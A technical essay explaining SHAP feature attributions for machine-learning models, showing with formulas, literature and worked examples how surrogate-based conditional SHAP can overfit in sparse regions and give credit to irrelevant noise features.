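# Why surrogate-based SHAP can credit irrelevant features where data are sparse

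## SHAP, unknown features and surrogate models

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model puts one loan applicant's risk of default at 20%, against 10% for the average applicant. SHAP splits the ten-point gap among the applicant's features, such as age and income, and each feature's share is its SHAP value. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017. They took the rule for splitting the gap from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. The rule needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

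SHAP depends on what the model would predict if some features were unknown. Most models can't make a prediction from an incomplete row, so these predictions have to be estimated. One way is to train a second model, called a surrogate, on a finite dataset. The surrogate can overfit in parts of the input space with few rows, and SHAP may then attribute a large share of the prediction to a feature that is pure noise.

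### The Shapley formula

Call the set of features $N$ and their number $n$. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that count as known while the others count as unknown. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

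The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins a coalition, and the fraction is the weight on that change. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. It reveals the features one at a time in a random order and records how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ appears. The SHAP value is the average of that change over all orders.

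Suppose the loan applicant has only two features, age and income. With neither known, the prediction is the average, 10%. It is 16% with only age known, 12% with only income known, and 20% with both. Age adds 6 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the mean, 7. Income adds 2 or 4, so its SHAP value is 3. The two values sum to the 10-point gap between the average prediction and the applicant's, as SHAP values always do.

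Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and twenty have more than a million, so software usually samples them to save computing time. Deciding how to calculate coalition values like 16% and 12% is harder, because Shapley's formula takes the value function as given.

### Two ways for a feature to be unknown

There are two main answers. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the case under explanation, $X$ for a random case from the population, and $\bar S$ for the features outside the coalition. Marginal SHAP uses

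$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

It keeps the known values, fills in the unknown ones from other rows, and averages the predictions. Conditional SHAP uses

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

which is the average prediction among cases that share the known values. If the known feature is a height of two metres, marginal SHAP will fill in the weight of anybody in the dataset, including people of 45 kilograms. Conditional SHAP averages only over the weights that two-metre people have. The two agree when the features are independent.

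Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP is also called "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region where real data lie. Writers disagree about which version is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the most common software, including the shap package, computes the marginal one. Part of the confusion comes from Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP with the conditional formula and then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent.

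*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives a small example of how much the two can differ. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. The first feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second matches it with probability $p$. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the two features' Shapley values sum to ½.

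Under the conditional formula, $v(\emptyset)=½$, $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. If we know only that $x_2=1$, then $x_1=1$ has a high probability $p$, so $v(\{2\})=p$. The second feature's SHAP value is therefore $½(p-½)+½(1-1)$. Under the marginal formula, $v(\{2\})$ stays at ½, so the second feature's SHAP value is 0.

| Chance that the features match | Marginal credit for $x_2$ | Conditional credit for $x_2$ | Conditional credit for $x_1$ |
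|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that giving credit to $x_2$ is a mistake. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask how the output changes when someone sets an input by hand. Setting $x_2$ by hand does not change $x_1$, but observing $x_2$ changes what one should expect $x_1$ to be, and conditional SHAP counts that change in expectation as credit for $x_2$. On this view, the marginal formula is the right one, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula better are misguided. Sundararajan and Najmi express the same objection as an axiom they call Dummy, under which a feature that the model never refers to should get zero credit.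 They worry that a protected attribute could get credit in a fairness audit, leading the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses it.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional SHAP in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They object that marginal SHAP runs the model on spliced inputs, such as a 45-kilogram giant, that are unlike anything in its training data, so its output may be arbitrary. They tested this on 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest SHAP values to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers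 when the noise was smallest and for two-thirds when it was largest. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. But Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves and could sample the conditional distributions directly, so the experiment supports conditional SHAP as a definition but doesn't show how well it can be estimated when those distributions are unknown.

They also use the fairness argument to support the opposite conclusion. They took a neural network that predicts income from census data and retrained it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal credit for sex over the dataset fell to zero. Conditional SHAP gave both networks much the same explanation. An auditor should therefore use marginal SHAP to check whether the model uses the column marked "sex", and conditional SHAP to check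 whether its predictions track sex in some other way.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application, and give an example for each side. Their example for the model side uses loan records. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set the features to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the test removes. An applicant who wants to know what to change still needs a ranking with this property.

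The data-side experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional SHAP helped by spreading credit back over the group. Using an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, gave marginal SHAP much of the same benefit.

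Recent work mostly follows this division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the marginal version for debugging and causal questions and the conditional version for predictive importance in the observed data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) likewise treats the conditional version as the relevant one for identifying which features carry information. Clarity also matters when explaining financial or other high-stakes decisions, and human readers may have their own preference. In the audit reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that treats every unknown feature as independent the clearest, even though it produces the most impossible inputs.

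### Why the clean test is a noise feature

Errors in a conditional estimator are hard to detect because credit for an unused feature doesn't by itself prove an error. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP credited body mass index even though the model didn't use it. This was correct under the method's definition, since body mass index carries information about the features that the model does use.

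Marginal and conditional SHAP both give zero credit to a noise feature, meaning one that the model does not use and that is independent of every other feature. Learning its value changes neither the prediction nor what we expect of the other features, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. Each bracket in the Shapley formula is then zero, and so is the SHAP value, as the last row of the table shows for the coin example. Any credit for a noise feature is therefore an error under either version of SHAP.

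The independence must hold against the other features jointly. For example, a model could have three features, two fair coin tosses and an indicator of whether they differ, and output the first toss. The indicator is independent of each toss separately, but together with the second toss it determines the first. When the first toss is 1, the indicator's correct conditional SHAP value is 1/12.

### Why conditional SHAP is hard to compute

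The obvious way to estimate $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ is to average the predictions for rows that match the known values exactly. This empirical estimator works when features take few values. Frye and colleagues could use it on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features.

Averaging predictions over the rows that match the known feature values fails with continuous features, because almost no two rows share a value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the case where every value in the row being explained is unique in the dataset. Once any one feature is known, the only matching row is that row itself. The first feature revealed therefore gets credit for the whole difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction, and the rest get none. When credit is averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same share, including noise features.

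They saw the effect on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three of the features, but after they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, all ten got identical credit. As a remedy, they tried counting two values as equal if the difference was less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The attributions changed with this threshold, and they found no clear rule for choosing it.

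Other methods model how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, for instance with a Gaussian distribution or a generative neural network, then draw samples and average the predictions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that these methods inherit the errors of the distribution they estimate. They also learn a whole distribution, although the Shapley formula requires only one average per coalition.

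### How the surrogate works

Frye and colleagues proposed to learn those averages directly, by ordinary supervised learning. Start with a row from the dataset, say an applicant aged 52 with an income of 40,000, and run the original model on the complete row. Suppose it returns 0.3. Now draw a random coalition, say age alone, and replace everything outside it with a marker value. Frye and colleagues used −1, which never occurred in their data. The surrogate receives (52, −1) as input and 0.3 as its target. The true outcome, whether the applicant defaulted, plays no part. Repeating this over many rows and many coalitions trains a single model $g$ to minimize

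$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\bigr].$$

Surrogate SHAP then explains a new case by masking it in the same way for each coalition, using $g(x_S)$ as the value function, and putting the results into the Shapley formula.

It isn't obvious that this should work. The target for (52, −1) is a prediction that depended on an income the surrogate can't see. But other applicants are 52 as well, and they have other incomes and other predictions. If those predictions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the surrogate has to answer all three with one number, and the number with the smallest total squared error is their mean, 0.5. In general, for any answer $c$,

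$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-c\bigr)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $c$. The second term is zero when $c$ equals the conditional expectation, which is the value function of conditional SHAP.

The derivation in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts 26 explanation methods into one framework, also requires the choice of coalition to be independent of the row. If training hid income mostly for rich applicants, the marker for a hidden value would itself be evidence that the applicant was rich. When the choice is independent, the total loss splits into a separate loss for each coalition, and a sufficiently flexible surrogate can minimize all of them at once.

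How often each coalition is drawn does not affect this ideal solution, but when training is limited, it determines which coalitions the surrogate is trained on most. Practice varies. Frye and colleagues draw coalitions with the Shapley weights. *Explaining by Removing* draws the size of the coalition first, because if a coin flip decided each feature and there were many features, nearly all coalitions would contain about half of them. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, flip a coin for each feature, but add fully known and fully masked rows so that the surrogate gets these two extremes right.

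Even a perfect surrogate has some squared error, because partial inputs don't fully determine the prediction. On the drug survey, the empirical estimator gives the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. The surrogate's error on test data was 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for a generative network and 0.0634 for filling in missing features from their marginal distribution. The surrogate also had the lowest error of the three on abalone measurements, census records and handwritten digits, but the lowest achievable error on those datasets is unknown. These errors are averages over a whole test set, so a few badly explained cases in a sparse region would hardly change them.

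Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) made the surrogate the default value function in *FastSHAP*, which trains another network to output all the SHAP values of a case in a single pass. To train the surrogate, they replaced squared loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions that has the same ideal solution. They chose the surrogate partly for speed, since it needs one evaluation per coalition where marginal SHAP averages over many rows, and partly because they wanted explanations to reflect the information in each feature. Their main accuracy tests compare FastSHAP's output with the values that slow, exhaustive sampling gives for the same surrogate, so they can't reveal an error in the surrogate itself. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same kind of value function, and *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, offers the surrogate as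 a standard option. Its version gives the surrogate a second set of inputs that mark which features are known, so it doesn't depend on a marker value that never occurs in the data.

A surrogate in this sense learns from masked inputs and only supplies the value function used to explain the original model. It differs from a mimic model, which learns from complete inputs to copy a black box or simulator and which analysts then explain in place of the original.

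The argument for squared loss concerns expected loss over the whole population, but a surrogate is trained to minimize loss over the rows in its dataset. If only one applicant is 52, the surrogate has a single target for that age, 0.3, and can average it only with targets for applicants of nearby ages. A surrogate flexible enough to treat age 52 separately can overfit to that one target instead.

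## Theory: why a surrogate overfits where data are sparse

A surrogate can return a wrong coalition value because it was trained on too few rows, or because it is too simple to represent the right value however many rows it gets. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to split the error of a SHAP value into two parts.

### Observation bias and structural bias

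Let $v(S)$ be the true conditional expectation for the case under explanation, $\hat v_m(S)$ the estimate from a dataset of $m$ rows, and $\hat v_\infty(S)$ the value that the same method would reach with unlimited rows. Then

$$\hat v_m(S)-v(S)=\underbrace{\hat v_m(S)-\hat v_\infty(S)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\hat v_\infty(S)-v(S)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

This holds for any three numbers, since the middle one cancels. It is useful because more data shrinks the first part and leaves the second alone. Putting the three value functions through the Shapley formula splits the error in feature $i$'s SHAP value in the same way:

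$$\phi_i(\hat v_m)-\phi_i(v)=\underbrace{\phi_i(\hat v_m)-\phi_i(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{\phi_i(\hat v_\infty)-\phi_i(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues call an explanation over-informative when its observation bias is large in absolute value, and under-informative when its structural bias is large in absolute value. They coined both terms and set no threshold for "large". The names describe typical symptoms. Too few rows can make a noise feature look informative, while a wrong assumption, such as independence between two copies of the same feature, can hide information that a feature carries. But the definitions allow either bias to be positive or negative, so an over-informative explanation may give a feature too little credit as well as too much.

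In statistics, "bias" usually means an error that remains after averaging over many possible samples. Observation bias, however, is specific to one dataset. Another sample of the same size would give a different value, and the average over many samples might be close to zero, so a statistician would call much of it variance. For estimators that average over similar rows, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) instead counts the error in modeling the conditional expectation as bias, and reserves "variance" for the error from sampling only some of the feature orders. Sampling more orders reduces that variance but does not affect observation bias or structural bias.

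The Shapley formula also determines which estimation errors matter. Write $e(S)$ for the estimation error on coalition $S$. Because the formula is linear, the observation bias of feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[e(S\cup\{i\})-e(S)\bigr].$$

An error that is the same before and after feature $i$ joins the coalition cancels out. A feature gets undeserved credit when adding it changes the error, for example when the dataset has many rows for $S$ and almost none for $S\cup\{i\}$. The attribution errors for all features sum to $e(N)-e(\emptyset)$. If the calculation uses the original model's prediction for the full coalition and the dataset average for the empty one, both terms are near zero, so any undeserved credit a noise feature gets is subtracted from the combined credit of the other features.

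Reducing observation bias tends to increase structural bias, and vice versa. Replacing every unknown feature with its value in one fixed baseline row requires no estimation, so the observation bias is zero, but the structural bias can be large. The empirical estimator, which averages over exactly matching rows, makes no assumptions about the data and is very sensitive to the number of rows. A neural surrogate lies between these two, depending on its size and training. Zhao and colleagues also list incomplete training as a cause of structural bias, although their definitions assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

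### What minimizes the training loss

With a dataset of $m$ rows, the surrogate's training loss is

$$L(g)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{S}p(S)\,\bigl(f(x^j)-g(x^j_S)\bigr)^2,$$

where $x^j$ is the $j$-th row and $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, worked out which function makes this loss as small as possible if $g$ can be any function at all. Their Proposition 1 states that it is the empirical estimator.

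The proof is short. Pick one coalition $S$ and one set of known values $x_S$, and suppose that $k$ rows in the dataset have exactly those values. The surrogate receives the same input for all $k$ rows, so it has to return the same number $c$ for all of them. Together they contribute

$$\frac{p(S)}{m}\sum_{j:\,x^j_S=x_S}\bigl(f(x^j)-c\bigr)^2$$

to the loss. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the best $c$ is the mean of the $k$ predictions. An unrestricted function can take a separate $c$ for every coalition and every set of known values, so it can reach all these minima at once. The result is the average over matching rows in every case, which is the empirical estimator.

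Frye and colleagues used the same calculation to justify the surrogate, but they averaged over the whole population and got the population's conditional mean, whereas Yeh and colleagues averaged over the dataset and got the dataset's conditional mean. The two means can differ greatly when $k$ is small, as it is for the only loan applicant aged 52.

The proposition matters because Sundararajan and Najmi had criticized the empirical estimator three years earlier for giving every feature the same credit when a row's values are unique. In another of their examples, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In nearly all rows, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one rare row both are 5. The average prediction is about 2.5 and the rare row's prediction is 25, and the estimator splits the difference equally between $x$ and $y$. It does this whether the table is the entire population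 or a sample. If the table is the entire population, the equal split is the correct conditional SHAP value, because $x=5$ guarantees $y=5$. If the table is a sample, the two fives may have occurred together by chance.

### How far the proposition reaches

Proposition 1 describes the lowest training loss that any function could achieve. A real surrogate is a network or tree with limited capacity, and its training may stop early or penalize large weights. Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly regularized surrogate may not converge to the empirical estimator. They maintain that it still doesn't capture the true conditional expectation, because training uses the original model's output only at the rows in the dataset, and changing the model anywhere else wouldn't change the surrogate. This argument is insufficient, because an estimate can depend only on a sample and still converge to the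 population value, as the average of an opinion poll does.

With continuous features, a new applicant usually matches no row in the dataset on any known feature. Then $k$ is zero, the empirical estimator is undefined, and every possible surrogate output gives the same training loss. The output depends on how the surrogate interpolates between rows, which the proposition doesn't address. The proposition applies most directly to explanations of the training rows.

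Where many rows match, a surrogate succeeds when it agrees with the empirical estimator. Frye and colleagues used that estimator as the ground truth on the drug survey.

The surrogate is a single network that uses the same weights for all coalitions, so patterns it learns from one coalition can improve its output for another. The unrestricted minimizer treats each coalition separately and doesn't get this benefit. However, the number of training examples overstates how much data the surrogate has. Masking one row in a thousand ways produces a thousand examples with the same target, and they contain no information about what the original model predicts for other, similar cases.

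The gap between training loss and validation loss (the loss on rows held out from training) gives a rough idea of how close real surrogates come to the limit. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural surrogate on census records and reported a training loss of 0.0136 and a validation loss of 0.0278. The validation loss is about twice the training loss, which suggests that the network partly memorized its targets, but both losses are averages, so we can't tell from them where in the data this happened.

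### The number of rows near the known values

Suppose that the surrogate's value for a coalition is, in effect, an average of the original model's predictions over $k$ rows whose known values are close to those of the case under explanation. If the rows are independent and the true coalition value is about the same across this neighborhood, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)}{k}.$$

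When the only known feature is a noise feature, knowing it doesn't narrow the range of predictions, so the variance of an average over $k$ rows is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/k$. If a model's predictions have a variance of 100, and so a standard deviation of 10, an average over one row will typically miss the true value by 10, over 100 rows by 1, and over 10,000 rows by 0.1.

The size of the dataset, $m$, affects the formula only through $k$. If one row in a thousand lies in the region, a dataset of 10,000 rows has about ten there and a dataset of a million has about a thousand. But a larger dataset doesn't help with the most extreme row. If a feature has no upper limit, a larger dataset usually contains larger extremes, and its largest value will again have few neighbors.

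The likely direction of the error depends on whether the case being explained is one of the $k$ rows. If it is, its own prediction has a weight of $1/k$ in the average. When a noise feature is the only known feature, the expected error is then $(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)])/k$, so the coalition value moves toward $f(x)$ and the noise feature gets part of the credit for the prediction. For a new case, all $k$ predictions belong to other rows, and the error can go in either direction.

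The local count also resolves a disagreement between the two papers. Zhao and colleagues say that the empirical estimator has no structural bias because it converges to the true value as the dataset grows, while Yeh and colleagues treat its faults as permanent. The first view is right for features with a limited number of values, where $k$ grows in proportion to $m$. With a continuous feature, the chance that a second row has exactly the same value is zero for any finite dataset, so $k$ stays at 1 and the error never goes away. To converge, an estimator has to include near matches. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (Zhao and Lai, 2019) explains that in nearest-neighbor regression, $k$ must grow with the dataset while $k/m$ shrinks to zero, so that the average covers more rows from a smaller neighborhood.

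Adding a feature to a coalition never increases the number of matching rows, because any row that agrees with the case on age and income, for example, also agrees with it on age alone. Sundararajan and Najmi call this the Downward Closure property. The number of matching rows can fall steeply. Suppose a dataset has a million rows and independent features, a tenth of the rows are close to the case on each ordinary feature, and a thousandth are close to it on a noise feature with an unusual value. The table shows how many rows remain, with the typical error in parentheses if the variance of the predictions stays at 100.

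| Ordinary features known | Rows left without the noise feature | Rows left with the noise feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.3) |
| 1 | 100,000 (0.03) | 100 (1) |
| 2 | 10,000 (0.1) | 10 (3) |
| 3 | 1,000 (0.3) | 1 (10) |

The noise feature carries no information, so the true coalition value is the same in both columns of each row. The estimates differ, however, and the Shapley formula counts the difference as the noise feature's contribution. The weight of these coalitions in the sum is not negligible, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order, which gives every coalition size the same total weight.

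The table overstates the errors in the larger coalitions, because known features usually narrow the range of possible predictions. Once the coalition contains every feature that the model uses, all rows that match it exactly have the same prediction, so averaging one row gives the same result as averaging a thousand. The worst case is when a coalition has few rows nearby and the prediction still depends heavily on the unknown features. A noise feature with a rare value can create this situation on its own, since it removes most of the nearby rows without reducing the uncertainty about the prediction.

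### Why ordinary validation misses the fault

Developers normally detect overfitting by measuring the loss on held-out rows. Even a perfect surrogate has some loss, so only loss above that level reflects a fault.

Suppose that 0.1% of rows lie in a sparse region, that the original model's predictions have variance 100, and that the surrogate's squared error in the region is also 100, as it would be if each value there came from a single row. The average loss then rises by at most

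$$0.001\times100=0.1.$$

The loss rises less if only the coalitions that include the unusual feature are affected. If the loss was 40 before, it is now at most 40.1. But within the region, the surrogate is typically off by 10, which is one standard deviation of the predictions.

A validation set of 1,000 rows would contain one row from the region on average, and 37% of such sets would contain none. Random variation in the loss is much larger than 0.1. If the surrogate's errors are roughly normal, an average loss of 40 over 1,000 rows has a standard error of about 1.8. Comparing two surrogates on the same rows removes much of this variation, but the comparison still depends on the one or two rows from the region. Validation will select a more flexible surrogate that fits the other 99.9% slightly better.

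Frye and colleagues tried surrogate networks with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 512 units and kept the one with the lowest average validation loss, which was the largest on all four datasets. They also repeated the training ten times with the same settings and took the small spread in test loss, 0.0001 or 0.0002, as a sign of stability. But the average loss can be that stable while the surrogate's outputs in a sparse region change considerably from run to run.

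Yeh and colleagues showed that the average loss constrains a surrogate so little that two surrogates with practically the same loss can give very different explanations. They retrained their census surrogate so that its output fell when the feature "sex" rose, but only in regions where they estimated the density of the data to be low. Elsewhere they kept it close to the original. The validation loss went from 0.0278 to 0.0277 and the training loss from 0.0136 to 0.0139, but the credit for sex fell by more than half. They did this to show that someone could hide a model's bias, so we can't infer from the result how often training goes wrong in this way by accident.

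The usual software also gives no margin of error that might serve as a warning. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that nearly all work on the conditional version produces only point estimates, and that the packages it examined give no confidence intervals with established coverage. It derives intervals for a feature's average importance across the population, so a few bad explanations in a sparse region could again go unnoticed.

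### Nearest neighbors, trees and neural networks

The variance formula treats the surrogate as a local average, but different kinds of model form that average differently. A nearest-neighbor surrogate averages the targets of the $k$ closest rows, with $k$ usually fixed in advance. It always has $k$ rows to average, but in a sparse region they are far away. Their expected outcomes may then differ a lot from the one it should estimate. Zhao and Lai therefore recommend a smaller $k$ where data are thin. Their rule counts the rows $r$ within a fixed distance and sets

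$$k=\lfloor Kr^{q}\rfloor+1,$$

where $K$ is a constant and the best $q$ is $4/(d+4)$ for $d$ features. If there are no rows within that distance, $k$ is 1.

They prove that this rule achieves the best possible rate of convergence for the average loss under their assumptions. But when only a noise feature is known, the true coalition value is the same everywhere, so distant rows are as good as near ones, and reducing $k$ to 1 increases the variance with no benefit. According to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), it is more common to choose $k$ by cross-validation or by splitting the data. When that gives one $k$ for the whole dataset, the sparse region has almost no influence on the choice.

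A large $k$ causes a different problem once other features are known. Suppose a useful feature has a value that raises the prediction, and the noise feature has an extreme value. The noise feature then accounts for most of the distance to any row, so the nearest rows are those with the most extreme noise values, whatever their value of the useful feature. Averaging these rows loses most of the information from the useful feature. The coalition value falls back toward the overall average, so the noise feature gets negative credit even though it has no effect on the prediction.

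A regression tree splits the data into groups called leaves and predicts the mean of each leaf, so the splits determine how many rows are averaged. In *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian (2022) studied regression trees in the simplest setting, where the outcome is a constant plus random variation and the features are irrelevant. A surrogate that predicts the original model's output from a noise feature alone faces the same task, because the correct prediction is the same for every input and the variation comes from the features the surrogate doesn't receive.

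A tree chooses the split that reduces the squared error most. When the features are irrelevant, splits differ only by chance, and the best one often separates a few rows at one end of the range from the rest. For a single feature and $m$ rows, Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the probability of a first split with between $m^a$ and $m^b$ rows on the left is at least $(b-a)/e$ in the limit of large $m$, for any $0<a<b<1$. The same holds on the right. With $a$ close to 0 and $b = ½$, this means that the smaller side has at most $\sqrt m$ rows at least 37% of the time. They conjecture that the true figure is 50%. In a dataset of a million rows, the smaller side would then have a thousand rows or fewer after one split, and later splits can divide them further.

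They describe the resulting error as a problem of variance, since the tree's output is right on average if the random variation is symmetric. They also note that such trees still have a small average error. Because a tree uses only the order of a feature's values, the risk is at the ends of the range, even if the data there are no thinner than elsewhere. A case beyond the last training row gets the mean of the outermost leaf, however few rows that leaf has.

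Honesty is the technique of building a tree on one half of the data and computing the leaf means on the other half. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, find that it barely helps with trees that estimate treatment effects, because the small leaves remain. A minimum leaf size limits the variance directly, but it can add bias where the true value changes within a leaf. Random forests, which average many trees built on random subsets of rows and features, do much better in the constant-outcome setting. These results are for trees that each solve one prediction problem, so a single tree trained on masked rows from all coalitions at once could behave differently.

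Neural networks may do the opposite and return something close to the overall average. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs tended toward a constant, often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which under squared loss is the average target. The researchers attribute this to the network's internal signals, which weaken for unfamiliar inputs, so the output depends mostly on constants learned in training.

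If a neural surrogate behaved this way, it would be right when only the noise feature is known, since the correct answer is then the overall average. It would be wrong when useful features are also known, because an extreme noise value would cancel their effect, as with nearest neighbors. But there are good reasons to doubt that the finding carries over. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and they found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. Far from the data, a network with a few numeric inputs and the common ReLU units, which output zero or a linear function of their input, follows a straight line that need not be flat.

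A sparse region still contains a few training rows, and a large network can fit them if training goes on long enough. Zhao and colleagues warn that even a well-trained network may overfit there, but they give no formula for how much. The amount of overfitting depends on the architecture, the length of training and the regularization, so for neural surrogates it must be measured in experiments.

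## Worked examples: how the surrogate's error becomes credit for noise

### One outlier among 100 rows

Zhao and colleagues illustrate over-informative explanations with an example small enough to work by hand. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_2$, so it ignores $x_1$. The features are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The dataset has 100 rows, including an outlier at (5, 1) whose $x_1$ value is far larger than that of any other row. The task is to explain the model's prediction for the outlier, which is 10.

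The table compares the correct value of each coalition with the empirical estimate, the average prediction over the rows that match exactly.

| Known features | Correct value | Empirical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 0 |
| $x_1=5$ | 0 | 10 |
| $x_2=1$ | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Only the second line is wrong. Knowing $x_1$ doesn't help predict $x_2$, so the prediction should stay at the average of 0. But the outlier is the only row with $x_1=5$, so the average over rows with that value is the outlier's own prediction.

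$x_1$ adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 5. The same calculation gives $x_2$ a value of 5. The correct values are 0 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. An error of 10 in one coalition value has moved half the credit to a feature the model never uses. A surrogate that reached the lowest possible training loss would give the same result, because by Proposition 1 it would equal the empirical estimator.

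Because the features are continuous, exact matching would produce this error for any row in the dataset, not only for the rare value $x_1=5$ to which Zhao and colleagues attribute it. Rarity matters once a surrogate pools similar rows. About eight of 100 rows would lie within 0.1 of an ordinary value such as 0.3, whereas the next-largest value after 5 would typically be about 2.5. A surrogate that smooths enough to be accurate at 0.3 can therefore still fit the outlier separately.

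### Two useful features and one outlying value

Yeh and colleagues give a similar example with three independent standard normal features. The model is $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ and does not use $x_3$. The row to explain is (3, −3, 10), where the prediction is 60 and the average prediction is 0. The first two features contribute 30 each, so the correct SHAP values are 30, 30 and 0.

In their example, the value of the coalition $\{x_3\}$ is close to 60 instead of 0, because 10 is far larger than any other value of $x_3$. They correctly put the value of $\{x_1\}$ at about 30 and conclude that $x_3$ will get more credit than $x_1$. They don't work out the SHAP values, but these can be calculated once the values of the other coalitions are known.

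Here, a surrogate memorizes a feature if it returns the row's own prediction whenever that feature is known. If it memorizes only $x_3$, every coalition that contains $x_3$ has the value 60. If it memorizes all three features, every coalition except the empty one has that value.

| Known features | Correct value | Only $x_3$ memorized | All three memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
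| $x_1$ | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| $x_2$ | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the surrogate memorizes only $x_3$, that feature adds 60 when it comes first, 30 when it comes second and nothing when it comes last, so its SHAP value is the mean, 30. The other two features get 15 each. If the surrogate memorizes all three, whichever feature comes first adds 60 and the others add nothing, so each of the three gets 20. Sundararajan and Najmi described this equal split for rows whose values are all unique.

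| | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ | Credit for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only $x_3$ memorized | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| All three memorized | 20 | 20 | 20 |

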